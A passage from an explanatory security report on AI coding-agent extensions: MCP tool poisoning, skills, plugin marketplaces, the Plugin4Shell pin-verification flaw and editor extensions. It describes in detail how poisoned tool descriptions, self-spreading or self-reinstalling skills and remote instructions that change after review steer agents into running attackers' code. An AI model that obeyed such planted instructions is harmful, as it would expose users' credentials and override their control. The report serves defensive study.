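A working agent also reads far more than one description. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning still works as a job gets longer. They gave agents a 20-round task with a harmless search tool and a malicious tool disguised as a translator. The malicious tool's description told the agent to call it whenever a particular piece of corrupted text appeared. The researchers inserted that text once per run, testing each round from 2 to 20, and repeated each test 20 times.

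The simple attack did badly. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, ignored the instruction from the start. The larger Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes followed it in the early rounds but soon almost never did.

The study measures this as persistence. An attack is ε-persistent if, in every round where its trigger appears, the agent chooses the malicious tool with a probability of at least ε. An attack that works 90% of the time in round 2 but never in round 15 is therefore only 0-persistent. For most models, the simple attack scored close to 0. The measure is demanding, and an attacker who needs to succeed only once could do so with a much less persistent attack.

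Zhou and colleagues then developed a stronger attack. They report that it remained effective across seven multi-round scenarios, transferred between models and resisted the defences they considered. The early failures therefore suggest that crude poisoning fades during long jobs, but not that long jobs protect an agent from a prepared attacker.

The Qwen-2.5 models date from 2024, so the simple attack's results on them may not carry over to current agents. The study counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool, but whether the call would expose anything depends on what the agent sends and what the harness allows. Neither MCPTox nor SEAL measures how many published servers have poisoned descriptions, so a developer cannot use their results to estimate how likely a particular server is to be malicious.

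### Descriptions that change after approval

Invariant Labs also warned about what it calls a "rug pull", in which a user approves a server with a harmless description and the server later supplies a different one. The protocol allows tool lists to change so that servers can, for example, add features. A server can notify clients of a change so they can fetch the new list, but the tools specification does not require clients to ask the user for approval again.

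Schneider cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients loaded new descriptions without asking the user to approve them. Some clients may have changed this since then. If a client still doesn't ask, the user's approval applies to old text that the model no longer receives.

The July revision lets a server state how long a client may reuse its tool list. This saves requests but only delays a hostile description. A client can do better by keeping a hash of the approved text and stopping when the text no longer matches, as Invariant Labs recommended. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies comparing tool schemas with a saved baseline and grading the severity of any change. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, lists cryptographic proof of a tool's origin as a possible defence. The content needs a separate check because a change can come from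 the publisher the user approved.

### What the specification requires

The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The specification gives words such as "must" binding force only when they appear in capitals, so this lower-case "must" is not binding. The overview also says that the protocol itself cannot enforce its principles on consent, and recommends that developers build consent into their applications.

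The tools page also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call (the page uses "SHOULD"). In auto mode, Claude Code generally sends calls to outside tools to a classifier instead of the user for review. The binding rules allow this, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle of explicit consent unless working in auto mode counts as consent.

The rules are stricter when a user installs a local server through a one-click link. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed them because some clients could run an installation command without showing it. A client that offers one-click setup MUST now show the exact command in full, warn that it could be dangerous and wait for explicit approval. Delimarsky acknowledged that users may approve a harmful command anyway and that attackers can make one look legitimate.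 The fake Postmark server would have been hard to catch this way, because an installation command does not show what a package contains.

Authorization has its own part of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). It applies to servers reached over HTTP and is optional. When a server uses it, the process usually goes like this:

1. The client contacts the server, which refuses the request and indicates where to sign in.
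2. The user signs in through a browser and approves the access.
3. The client receives a token, a temporary credential that it includes in every later request.

The client must specify which server a token is for. The server must reject tokens meant for another service, and it must not pass a client's token on to anyone else. These rules make it harder to use a token at a service it wasn't issued for. The July revision also requires clients to check which sign-in service issued a response, if the response identifies it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement says this fixes a vulnerability that let attackers exploit confusion between two sign-in services.

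Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should not use this process. They take their credentials from the environment in which they start.

Authorization controls who can use a server and what they can do there. It doesn't assure the user that the server's own code or descriptions are safe, since a malicious server can also implement sign-in correctly.

The tools page has a similar weakness in how it divides duties. Servers MUST validate their inputs, control access, rate-limit calls and sanitize their outputs. Clients SHOULD ask the user before sensitive operations, show the user the inputs, check results before passing them to the model and keep logs. A malicious server author will ignore the requirements, and the client, which is better placed to protect the user, has mostly recommendations to follow.

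### How far schemas and approval limit the risk

MCP arguably limits these risks already, because each tool has a schema that defines its inputs and the harness can ask the user before every call. Li and colleagues rated MCP as better protected than skills, partly because skills have much less structure.

Both measures help. A tool that accepts only a record number gives an attacker little room to extract a private key. Complete approval prompts would have given the user a chance to stop both of Invariant Labs' attacks, because the calls' arguments contained the stolen key and the attacker's email address. But Invariant Labs notes that an attacker could tell the model to disguise the data first.

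The main weakness of schemas is that the server's author writes them. The malicious number tool had an extra text field, so the stolen files fitted its schema. A schema also does not limit what a description can contain or what the server's program does after a call arrives.

Approval has different gaps. It could not have stopped the mcp-remote attack, because that attack needed no tool call, and it would not have revealed the extra recipient in the Postmark case. When a warning sign appears in the approval prompt, the user still has to notice it, and most testers in Anthropic's study did not refuse a clearly dangerous command.

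Annotations could help clients decide when to ask the user for approval. By default, the protocol treats a tool without annotations as one that may change things, destroy data and interact with the outside world. But a server can falsely label a destructive tool as read-only, so clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. According to the protocol's maintainers, most clients treat any installed server as trusted.

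Approving calls one at a time also makes it hard to judge how they combine. A user may reasonably let an agent read a web page, open a private file and then send a message, without noticing that the message follows instructions from the page. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest that clients could become stricter after an agent reads untrusted content. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, and some aimed to help track whether an agent had read such content.

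The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool cannot leak data. In the repair job, a developer could give the database server an account that can only read test data, and block the server's process from reaching anything else. That would contain the server's program, but a hostile description could still influence how the agent uses its other tools.

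## Skills as instructions that act like programs

A poisoned tool description works because the model may obey text that was only meant to describe a tool. A skill's author doesn't need to disguise instructions this way, because developers install skills for the model to follow. The risk depends on what the author can put into a skill and how much of it someone can check beforehand.

### How a skill loads

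Skills load in stages, which Anthropic calls "progressive disclosure". In the login-test repair, the model starts with only the name and description of the colleague's skill, and loads the full instructions when the skill seems to fit the task. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the names and descriptions of all installed skills go into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. The full instructions may refer to other files in the folder, such as a list of known faults, which the model opens only if it needs them. They may also call for a bundled script, which runs with the agent's permissions.

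The skill's author also writes its description, which influences when the model loads the rest of the skill. A very broad description could lead the model to load the skill for tasks the developer never had in mind. Anthropic lists Claude Code header settings that limit this, including one that stops the model from loading a skill unless the user starts it and another that restricts automatic loading to work on certain files.

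In Claude Code, the text of a skill can contain shell commands. According to AgentWiki, which summarises Anthropic's documentation, the harness runs these commands and replaces each one with its output before the model reads the skill. An author might use this to insert an up-to-date list of the files a developer has changed. The model does not control whether the commands run, so a SKILL.md file can contain working code even when the folder has no scripts.

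### Document or program?

A careful reader can judge a skill by reading it if it is a document, but if it is a program, someone should also review its code, limit what it can reach and check each new version. Three versions of the login-test skill show how accurate each view is.

The document view fits fairly well when a skill contains only advice, such as "check the test data before changing the code". A reviewer can read everything the agent will read, and anything the agent does as a result is a tool call that the harness can check.

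But advice alone can still cause harm when the reader is an agent, because an agent may carry out requests that a person would probably ignore. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, describes a skill that is presented as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents and encourages them to spread it. VirusTotal calls this a "semantic worm" because it reaches new machines through the agent itself. Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents, found a skill with instructions for the agent to edit its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it.

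Now suppose the skill includes a script that resets the test database. This version of the skill is a program in the ordinary sense. Its instructions might be a single line telling the agent to run the script, and reading that line reveals almost nothing because the behaviour is in the code. The harness also receives only the command that starts the script, not each action the script takes.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration by security researchers at Cato CTRL in which a skill advertised as a GIF maker could download and run ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Once the user had approved the skill as an image tool, it could take further steps without another approval prompt.

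Liu, Wang and colleagues analysed 31,132 skills and found that 88.5% contained only instructions. They report that skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have a vulnerability, but this figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in probability when a problem is common. If the ratio applies to the whole dataset, about 40% of skills with scripts and 24% of the others had a vulnerability, making vulnerabilities about 1.7 times as likely in skills with scripts. Skills with scripts also give a scanner more material to flag.

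In the last version, the skill tells the agent to follow the latest repair guide on the colleague's website. Reading the skill and reviewing its code is not enough, because the guide's instructions are outside the skill and can change at any time.

Moltbook, a site for AI agents, published a skill that told agents to check regularly for a new version and replace their saved instructions with it. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, a study by the security company Snyk, warn that Moltbook's operator could have used the updates to take over the agents of all 1.5 million users, though they do not say that it did. An honest author could easily choose the same design because automatic updates are convenient.

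Treating a skill as a program is safer in all three cases, including pure advice, because the agent can act on any of this text. The document view is still right that a model interprets a skill afresh each time, so a harmless test run is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary software.

### What the percentages count

Studies of skill marketplaces have produced alarming percentages, but they often add together three different findings:

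- **A risky pattern** is a feature that could help an attacker but that honest skills also have, such as reading public web pages.
- **A vulnerability** is a weakness that someone else could exploit, such as a password that the author left in the instructions.
- **Confirmed malice** means that someone has examined the skill and established that it was built to do harm.

*Agent Skills in the Wild*, from January 2026, describes its method in the most detail. In December 2025, two months after Claude Code introduced skills, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from the marketplaces skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed. They note that malicious skills may have been more common in the deleted repositories.

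The researchers' scanner first looked for suspicious patterns in text and code, and a language model then assessed the skills it had flagged. Overall, 26.1% of skills had at least one "vulnerability". Because the model's assessments varied slightly between runs and with the wording of its prompt, the researchers put the true figure between 23% and 30%.

To check the scanner, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. The scanner found 52 of the 63 skills they considered vulnerable and wrongly flagged eight others. Four of those eight were legitimate security tools, which need access to sensitive resources.

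The scanner therefore did fairly well at finding what the researchers were looking for, but they defined "vulnerability" broadly. They state that the term includes deliberate attacks, careless code and dangerous patterns, and that their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. Even failing to pin a software library to a specific version counts, which is poor practice but very common in ordinary software.

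The paper also reports that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". The researchers assigned each pattern a severity before looking at the full dataset, so this figure does not come from investigating 1,600 skills individually. For example, downloading and running an outside script counts as high severity, although some legitimate installers do it. The 5.2% is better read as the share of skills that warrant a closer look.

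### Snyk's audit and its headline

The Snyk report comes from the company's ToxicSkills audit of February 2026. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills that had appeared at some point on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. They counted each combination of author and skill once, no matter how many versions it had, but counted copies under new names separately.

The researchers found that 36.8% of the skills had at least one issue and 13.4% had a critical one. They checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9% of the total. They did not have time to check every flagged skill, so the real number was probably higher. The figure counts uploads rather than attackers, and one publisher had produced more than forty skills with the same pattern.

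Snyk's blog post about the audit is much less careful. Its headline reports prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads (Snyk, 2026), but the post's own tables give 2.6% and 76. The headline figures are actually the share and number of skills with any issue at all.

The post also says that 10.9% of ClawHub skills contained exposed passwords or keys, while the technical report gives 0.7%. The report's figure for suspicious downloads is 10.9%, so someone may have copied the wrong row. *The Agent Skill Supply Chain Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) then repeated the higher figure.

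### How common confirmed malice is

Other counts vary widely. Koi (2026), the company that found the fake Postmark server, first reported 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. By 16 February it had raised the count to 824 among more than 10,700. Vaughan cites a February study by Liu and others that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 by examining their behaviour. The security company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and classed more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

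| Count | Skills examined | Flagged for any reason | Classed as malicious | Commercial interest |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 26.1% | Not established | First author works at a security firm |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 36.8% | 1.9%, confirmed by hand | Snyk sells security products |
| Koi | Over 10,700 | Not given | About 7.7% | Sells security products |
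| February study cited by Vaughan | 98,380 | Not given | 0.16%, confirmed by behaviour | Not stated |
| ESET, reported by Expert Insights | About 900,000 | About 2.8% as "suspicious" | About 0.3% | Sells security products |

Differences between marketplaces probably explain part of this spread. The highest shares come from ClawHub, where attackers uploaded malicious skills in batches in early 2026, while the larger collections include a much wider range of skills. The companies may also have defined "malicious" differently. No single percentage applies to all skills, and the ClawHub figures are a poor guide to the risk of installing a popular skill for Claude Code.

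Snyk also scanned the 100 most used skills on another registry, skills.sh, and found no critical issues. Up to 9% had weaker warning signs, such as handling outside content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought popularity might be filtering out bad skills, but warned that people can inflate download counts. Five months later, malicious skills were on skills.sh's trending list.

### Clones that turned malicious

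In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described an attack that used copied skills. On 2 July, the attacker copied the whole public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills, and published it under a nearly identical name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were still harmless. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide that led agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys, but the skills kept their names and install counts.

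The attacker used staged loading. The main instructions described ordinary tasks, and the harmful text was in a secondary file that the agent would open only if it had to install Paperclip. Some skills also sent the agent to another skill in the set, which referred to the setup guide. A reviewer who read only the main file of one skill would have found nothing wrong.

The same attacker put two packages on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills remained available for about three weeks after they became malicious. Zenity then reported them, and GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed them within twelve hours. This is only one attacker, but the difference suggests that fewer people were watching the skill registry.

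By then the displayed install counts for the family totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity warns that this is not the number of people who installed the skills. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, several skills each showed nearly 300,000 installs. The most likely explanation is that most users installed the whole set at once, so each installation was counted several times. The total would then represent roughly 300,000 installations of the set, which could still include repeat installs by the same user or installs by automated systems.

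Even that count would overstate the number of victims, because some installs happened before the skills turned malicious, and an agent that never opened the setup guide would not have followed its instructions. Zenity advises treating a machine as compromised only if the malicious program ran on it, and investigating other installations. It does not know how many people lost credentials. The company launched a free skill-testing service when it announced its findings, so it had a reason to publicise the largest number.

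### A skill that passed review

The Paperclip clones became dangerous when the attacker changed their files, but AIR, a security company then preparing to launch its own skill marketplace, showed that a skill can become dangerous without any change to its files.

The Hacker News (2026) describes the experiment, which AIR published in June. AIR wrote a skill and presented it as a way to build a marketing web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. It submitted the skill to a marketplace repository that had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill then appeared under the repository's star count. AIR also advertised it on Instagram.

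For setup, the skill sent agents to an outside documentation page that AIR controlled. At first the link led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe. After people had installed it, AIR changed the page to include instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR says these messages came from more than 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts.

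In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) reconstructed the case from the submission, the review and the skill, all of which were public on GitHub. The skill was still available in September. Hoppe, who works for a company that offers AI training, marked which details came only from AIR.

According to the reconstruction, the skill did enter the marketplace, and its text contained no malicious line. Its instructions were to rely on the current documentation, install anything missing and not bother the user with technical details. A good author might write the same instructions for new software. Only the documentation address was wrong, and a reviewer would have had to know where Google keeps its real documentation to notice.

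AIR's records are the only source for how many agents followed the changed page and whose they were, and the public files can't confirm either. The Hacker News also treats AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent as unconfirmed. Some harnesses would still have required approval from the user or a classifier before running a downloaded script, but a user who had just asked for setup help would have had an obvious reason to agree.

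Anthropic's documentation had already warned that external links are risky because their content can change after someone has vetted the skill, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. Pinning the skill to a reviewed version would not have prevented the linked content from changing, since the skill's own files stayed the same.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on outside content that could control the agent, compared with 21% of the skills they confirmed as malicious. SiliconANGLE reported that AIR later counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that took instructions from unverified outside sources, with 6.7 million installs in total. As with the Paperclip clones, the number of installs may be much larger than the number of users.

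### Skills with abandoned sources

AIR's next project relied on skills that people had already accepted. A skill may depend on a repository or web address that its owner later abandons. If someone else can register the old name, they can decide what the skill receives from then on. This can happen even if the skill's author and original reviewer both acted honestly.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that 925 skills in use were open to this kind of takeover and that the problem affected 134,000 agents. AIR describes it as taking over the repositories behind the skills. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* differs slightly, saying that the skills loaded instructions and software from dead links that AIR then registered. Sequoia is an investor in AIR, so its account is not independent confirmation.

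The 134,000 figure appears to count agents that had the skills installed. An installed skill may not fetch anything until someone uses it, so AIR may have run code on fewer machines. The weakness is still serious, because someone else can take control of a skill without any visible change to its name. Ratings based on a skill's source, such as Hermes's trust tiers, would not detect this unless the harness also checked who controlled everything the skill depended on.

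### No signature check in OpenClaw

A harness could at least check that a skill's files are the ones its publisher released. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) found that OpenClaw did not do this. When a user installed a skill, OpenClaw copied its files into the workspace without checking a digital signature, which would identify the publisher, or a list of hashes, which would reveal altered files.

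OpenClaw then put the raw text of SKILL.md into the model's input and treated it as coming from the operator, the person in charge of the agent. The model had no reliable way to tell a stranger's instructions from the operator's own.

Suwansathit and colleagues examined a real attack that exploited this trust. A skill on ClawHub was advertised as providing financial data but had no such function. Its instructions required users to first install a helper program, which was malware that the attacker hosted elsewhere. The agent passed this request on, and a user who trusted the agent might run the program. If so, OpenClaw's command checks would not apply, because the user had run the command instead of the agent.

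ClawHub added automatic screening after the first attacks. In a study from February to May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills there that the screening had not blocked. Unit 42 reported the skills, and OpenClaw then banned the accounts behind them.

Signature checks would have helped with only some of these attacks. A harness that compared the Paperclip clones with the hashes of a reviewed version would have detected the new setup guide. But the author of the fake finance skill could have signed it like any other publisher, and AIR's test skill would have passed every comparison because only a web page changed.

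## Plugins and marketplaces

A developer who installs a skill accepts one folder, while a plugin can bundle skills, hooks and MCP servers that the developer normally accepts in one decision. How much that decision covers depends on how the plugin gets from a catalogue to the developer's machine and who can change it afterwards.

### From catalogue entry to installed parts

Claude Code registers Anthropic's official marketplace by default, and users can add others from GitHub, another code-hosting site or a folder on their own machine. Installation then takes five steps:

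1. Claude Code saves a local copy of the marketplace's catalogue. Each entry gives a plugin's name and its source, the place where its files are.
2. The user chooses a plugin and approves the installation.
3. Claude Code fetches the files from the source and copies them into a cache on the user's machine.
4. It reads the plugin's manifest, an optional file that describes the plugin and can point to its parts.
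5. It adds each part to the registry for its type. Skills join the list that the model sees, hooks join the table of events, and MCP servers join the agent's other server connections.

A plugin's files can be stored outside the marketplace that lists it. Anthropic allows the source to be another git repository, an npm package, a zip file on a website, or a folder that a command creates on the user's machine. The people who run a marketplace may therefore have no control over the code it lists. When a command creates the folder, it runs before any part of the plugin is in place.

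A plugin's manifest may not list all of the plugin's components either. According to Anthropic, a catalogue entry can also define hooks and MCP servers. By default, the manifest is the authority on the plugin's components, but the marketplace's owner can change that with one setting. A reviewer should read the catalogue entry as well as the plugin's files.

Updates can come from the marketplace's owner, who can change the catalogue, or from the plugin's author, who can change the files at the source. Users can refresh their copy of the catalogue manually. Claude Code also updates plugins automatically, but by default only those from the official marketplace. Automatic updates deliver security fixes quickly, but they would deliver a malicious version just as quickly.

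A plugin author can slow updates by setting a version label. According to Anthropic, users of a labeled plugin receive an update only when the label changes. Without a label, Claude Code uses the identifier of the latest commit (a saved set of changes in git), so every commit counts as a new version. The label doesn't identify what is in the files users receive.

### One approval for every part

A user who approves a plugin also trusts every component bundled in it and everything those components depend on.

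Suppose a developer adds a marketplace and installs a plugin from it that is advertised as a code formatter. The plugin contains a skill that explains formatting conventions, a hook that runs the formatter after every edit, and a local MCP server that looks up style rules. The table shows which questions remain after the developer has decided to add the marketplace and install the plugin.

| Part | Later questions to the user | What nobody asked |
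| - | - | - |
| Skill | Perhaps whether to allow the tool calls it leads to | Whether the model should follow this author's instructions in future sessions |
| Hook | None | Which program it runs, and whether that program may use the developer's privileges |
| MCP server | Perhaps whether to allow calls to its tools | Which files its program may read, and where it may send them |
| Next version | None, if updates are automatic | Whether new parts are acceptable, such as a hook added by an update |

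Nothing in this plugin is malicious, and its description, "Formats your code", is accurate. But the description is a poor guide to what the plugin can do, because its hook and server normally run with the developer's privileges.

Red Hat's August 2026 guidance for plugin maintainers describes a chain in which a skill can invoke a command, the command can call a script, and the script can contact an MCP server, although the user agreed only to an installation. The harness checks only the model's tool calls in this chain.

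Ordinary software works similarly. People who install a text editor don't approve each library inside it, and a separate prompt for every part of a plugin would probably add to approval fatigue. A better installation prompt could put the parts that run code, the hook and the local server, at the top of the list. The user would still make only one decision, but would better understand what they were approving.

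Plugins in an official marketplace can still have security weaknesses. Red Hat reports that the company Pluto Security found one in Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's own marketplace. Hookify read rules from the project folder and passed them to the model through a trusted channel, so anyone who could plant a file in a project could influence the agent. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, all five attack texts made the model leak secrets. Anthropic closed the report because it considers a project's instructions trusted once the user has agreed to trust the folder. Users who installed Hookify for convenience might not have expected it to widen what that agreement covered.

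### How often plugins change

Approval at installation is worth less because plugins change afterwards. In August 2026, researchers at Queen's University in Canada published *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins*, a study of how Claude Code plugins develop. They searched GitHub on 2 April and found 10,646 repositories with a marketplace catalogue. They kept the 1,926 with at least ten stars, which held 8,351 plugins that they could analyse, and examined the 77,773 commits that had changed plugin files.

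The median repository had 13 such commits, and only 6% had just one. That is a fair amount of change in a short time, since 84.5% of the repositories were less than six months old. The total rose from 2,923 commits in October 2025 to 25,618 in March 2026, partly because of new repositories.

The work came from 3,948 authors, about two per repository. Claude co-authored 34.9% of the commits. This is probably an undercount, because the count relies on labels and other traces that developers can remove. Most marketplaces (72.1%) offered a single plugin, but three large collections held 12.1% of all the plugins in the sample.

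Plugin commits labelled as documentation often change instructions that the model reads, whereas documentation changes in ordinary software usually leave the program's behaviour alone. This was true of 37 of the 50 commits the researchers examined. They then used a language model to reclassify all 8,007 commits with that label, and only 16% were documentation for people. A reviewer who skips documentation changes would miss most of these edits to the agent's instructions.

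Reviewing instructions separately from code has a similar problem. The researchers looked at 64 proposed changes that altered both a skill's script and its written instructions. In 50 of them, the instructions changed because the script did. For example, when a script gains a new option, the instructions have to explain it before the agent can use it properly.

The study did not look for attacks, and most of the changes were presumably harmless. Many only raised a version number. The sample also leaves out the least popular repositories, which may change less. Even so, reviewing a plugin once and then leaving automatic updates on gives little assurance about the version in use. A team could compare each update with the version it reviewed, or stay on that version until it has time to review a newer one.

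### What a maintainer can check

Users depend heavily on what a plugin's maintainers do before they release a change. Red Hat's advice starts with the repository, because anyone who can add code there can reach every user who installs or updates the plugin. Its main recommendations are:

- Nobody should be able to change the published branch directly, and administrators should have no exemption.
- A second person should read every change, and two should approve changes to sensitive files, such as those that control releases.
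- Automated checks should look for exposed passwords and dangerous code, and a failed check should block the change.
- Publishing should be a separate step, with short-lived credentials in place of a permanent key that someone could steal.

Red Hat also recommends testing any claim made about a plugin's behaviour. If a plugin is supposed to make no network connections, an automated test should fail if it makes one. A maintainer can also publish a list of what the plugin reads and what it sends elsewhere, so that users can compare the list with what the plugin actually does.

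These measures make it harder for an attacker to do damage with one stolen account, but they are demanding for small projects. A plugin with one maintainer has no second person to read each change, and Red Hat concedes that reviewing everything can feel like a ceremony. The guidance mentions tools Red Hat sells for signing and tracking software, but most of the advice doesn't depend on them.

Agents also help people write plugins faster, but not review them faster. Red Hat warns that an agent can easily produce a convincing summary of a change, but that the summary is no substitute for reading the change itself.

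Automated checks help least with skills. A scanner can recognise a dangerous function in a script, but a harmful sentence may look like any other instruction. Red Hat advises reviewers to check whether a skill reads files that its purpose doesn't require, sends data elsewhere, claims priority over the user's request or instructs the agent to hide a step. Legitimate skills can do some of these things too. For instance, a deployment skill needs to contact a server, but a formatting skill probably has no reason to read cloud credentials.

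Maintainers also cannot review changes to a remote MCP server that the plugin uses, because its operator makes them outside the plugin's repository.

### What pinning should guarantee

Pinning is meant to keep a reviewed plugin from changing. Each commit in a git repository has a 40-character hash calculated from its contents and history, so different files should produce a different hash. A marketplace's owner can review one commit and record its hash in the catalogue. For the pin to work, the agent has to do three things:

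1. Request the version with that hash.
2. Check that the files it received are that version.
3. Stop the installation if they are not.

When a marketplace pins a plugin to the hash of a reviewed version, users keep those files until the marketplace's owner chooses a new hash, even if the plugin's author publishes something else. The files may still be unsafe, since a reviewer may have missed a problem, and the pin doesn't cover any remote server or web page that the plugin relies on. A pin also blocks good updates along with bad ones, so the owner has to choose a new hash when the plugin needs a security fix.

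Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's marketplace includes an optional field for a commit hash when a plugin's source is a git repository. npm sources take a version number instead. Red Hat's guidance is therefore too broad in stating that the marketplace has no version pinning and no content hash, but its warning does apply to git entries that leave the field empty. A user who reinstalls such a plugin may receive whatever its author published most recently.

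### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, AIR, the company behind the fake Stitch skill, announced that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI had been requesting the pinned version of a plugin without verifying that they received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the installation would still appear to match the pin. AIR called the flaw Plugin4Shell.

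The attacker could be the plugin's author, someone who stole a maintainer's account, or a repository's new owner. Even if the marketplace is honest and reviews plugins carefully, the attacker's code could run with the developer's privileges once the plugin is installed.

The attack AIR calls "zero-click" requires the victim to have already installed a plugin or to install one. After that, it needs no action from the user if automatic updates are on. If they are off, the user has to install or update the plugin. AIR's headline also refers to millions of affected agents, which is its estimate of how many were vulnerable, not evidence that any were attacked.

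AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Their responses differed:

| Product | First fixed version | Status |
| - | - | - |
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 | Fixed; Anthropic confirmed this to AIR on 17 June |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Fixed; AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No fix reported by late September; status in December unconfirmed |
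| Gemini CLI | None | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the product |

Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI, having already moved consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June. The flaw therefore remains for anyone who still installs plugins with Gemini CLI. GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI had described pinned installations as immune to later changes in a plugin's repository, but AIR found that protection missing.

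The fixes have little public documentation. OpenAI listed the new check in Codex's changelog, but the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes without mentioning it. Teams that read release notes to decide when to update would not have learned from them that this version fixed a security flaw. The Hacker News reported that, as of 18 September, the flaw had no identifier in the public vulnerability database and none of the vendors had published an advisory. This makes it harder for companies to find affected machines with their usual tools.

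The repair was simple. AIR explained that the agent needed to compare what it had received with the pin and stop if they differed. Updating protects later installations but may not reveal whether an earlier one fetched the wrong code. A team that relied on pins before updating could check by comparing its installed plugins with the versions it reviewed.

Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, cites Plugin4Shell as a reason to treat an agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer. The advice is sensible, but Plugin4Shell is weak evidence for it. The flaw was a missing check in the ordinary software that installs plugins, so an agent would have been just as exposed even if its model resisted every prompt injection.

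### Whether it was the first, and who could fix it

AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is hard to accept. AIR argues that earlier research targeted the model or the agent itself, but the same announcement describes AIR's earlier takeover of skills through the repositories behind them, which also relied on a weakness in how extensions reach users. A year before Plugin4Shell, the fake Postmark server had shown that an attacker could reach agents through a package registry, although that was an attack and did not depend on a flaw in an agent.

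More plausibly, Plugin4Shell may be the first published case in which several major agents failed to enforce a plugin's pin. That would be important even without the broader claim, because a cautious team would use a pin to protect itself against the earlier attacks.

AIR also says that a marketplace cannot fully fix the flaw. In one sense this is clearly right, because the agent fetches the files, so only the agent can check what arrived. A correct hash in the catalogue doesn't help unless something compares it with those files.

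AIR acknowledges that marketplaces could block the main form of the attack by accepting plugins only from certain code-hosting sites, in practice GitHub. That would exclude other sites that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI, which had a different form of the flaw. AIR also says that customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected. AIR has an interest in saying so, but if the claim is true, some protection was possible outside the agents.

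A marketplace could also keep reviewed copies of plugins in its own repository. A plugin's author could then no longer change what users receive, but the marketplace would have to protect its repository and copy over security fixes. Many marketplaces already store plugin files in their own repositories. Of the 9,565 catalogue entries that the Queen's University researchers collected, at most 13% pointed to files elsewhere. In many small marketplaces, though, the operator probably also wrote the only plugin, so storing the files there adds no independent review.

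The agents' developers therefore had to add the missing check, and marketplaces could limit the damage in the meantime. Marketplace protections matter more for Copilot users without a confirmed fix, as do company allowlists that restrict plugin sources.

### Editor extensions

Developers can also install extensions in the code editor where they use an agent. These are easy to confuse with agent plugins, especially in products such as Cursor that support both. An agent plugin adds parts to the agent's harness, while an editor extension adds code to the editor and can do harm even if the developer never starts an agent.

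Cursor and several other editors take extensions from Open VSX, a public registry. In June 2026 researchers disclosed two extensions there that looked useful but contained hidden malicious code. The security company Corgea warned that such code runs in the editor and may be able to reach access keys and cloud credentials. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* (2026) describes a larger case, in which 77 extensions imitating legitimate tools appeared between 26 July and 1 August and sent data to a single newly registered domain.

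The agent's own safeguards offer little protection against editor extensions. An extension can act without the model making a tool call, so the agent's permission rules and classifier may never check what it does. Pinning every agent plugin would not help either, because the editor installs its extensions separately.

Some agents are available as editor extensions. A counterfeit extension could run an attacker's code as soon as the editor loaded it, before the developer had chosen a permission mode or installed any plugins. Developers who use an agent this way need to check the publisher of the editor extension as well as the source of each plugin they add to the agent.

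## Hooks that wrap tool calls

A plugin can install hooks that run before or after the agent's tool calls. A pre-tool hook can change the agent's request, and a post-tool hook can change the result it receives. Developers use both to enforce rules that the model might not follow, but a carelessly written or malicious hook can mislead the agent in the same ways.

### One query, step by step

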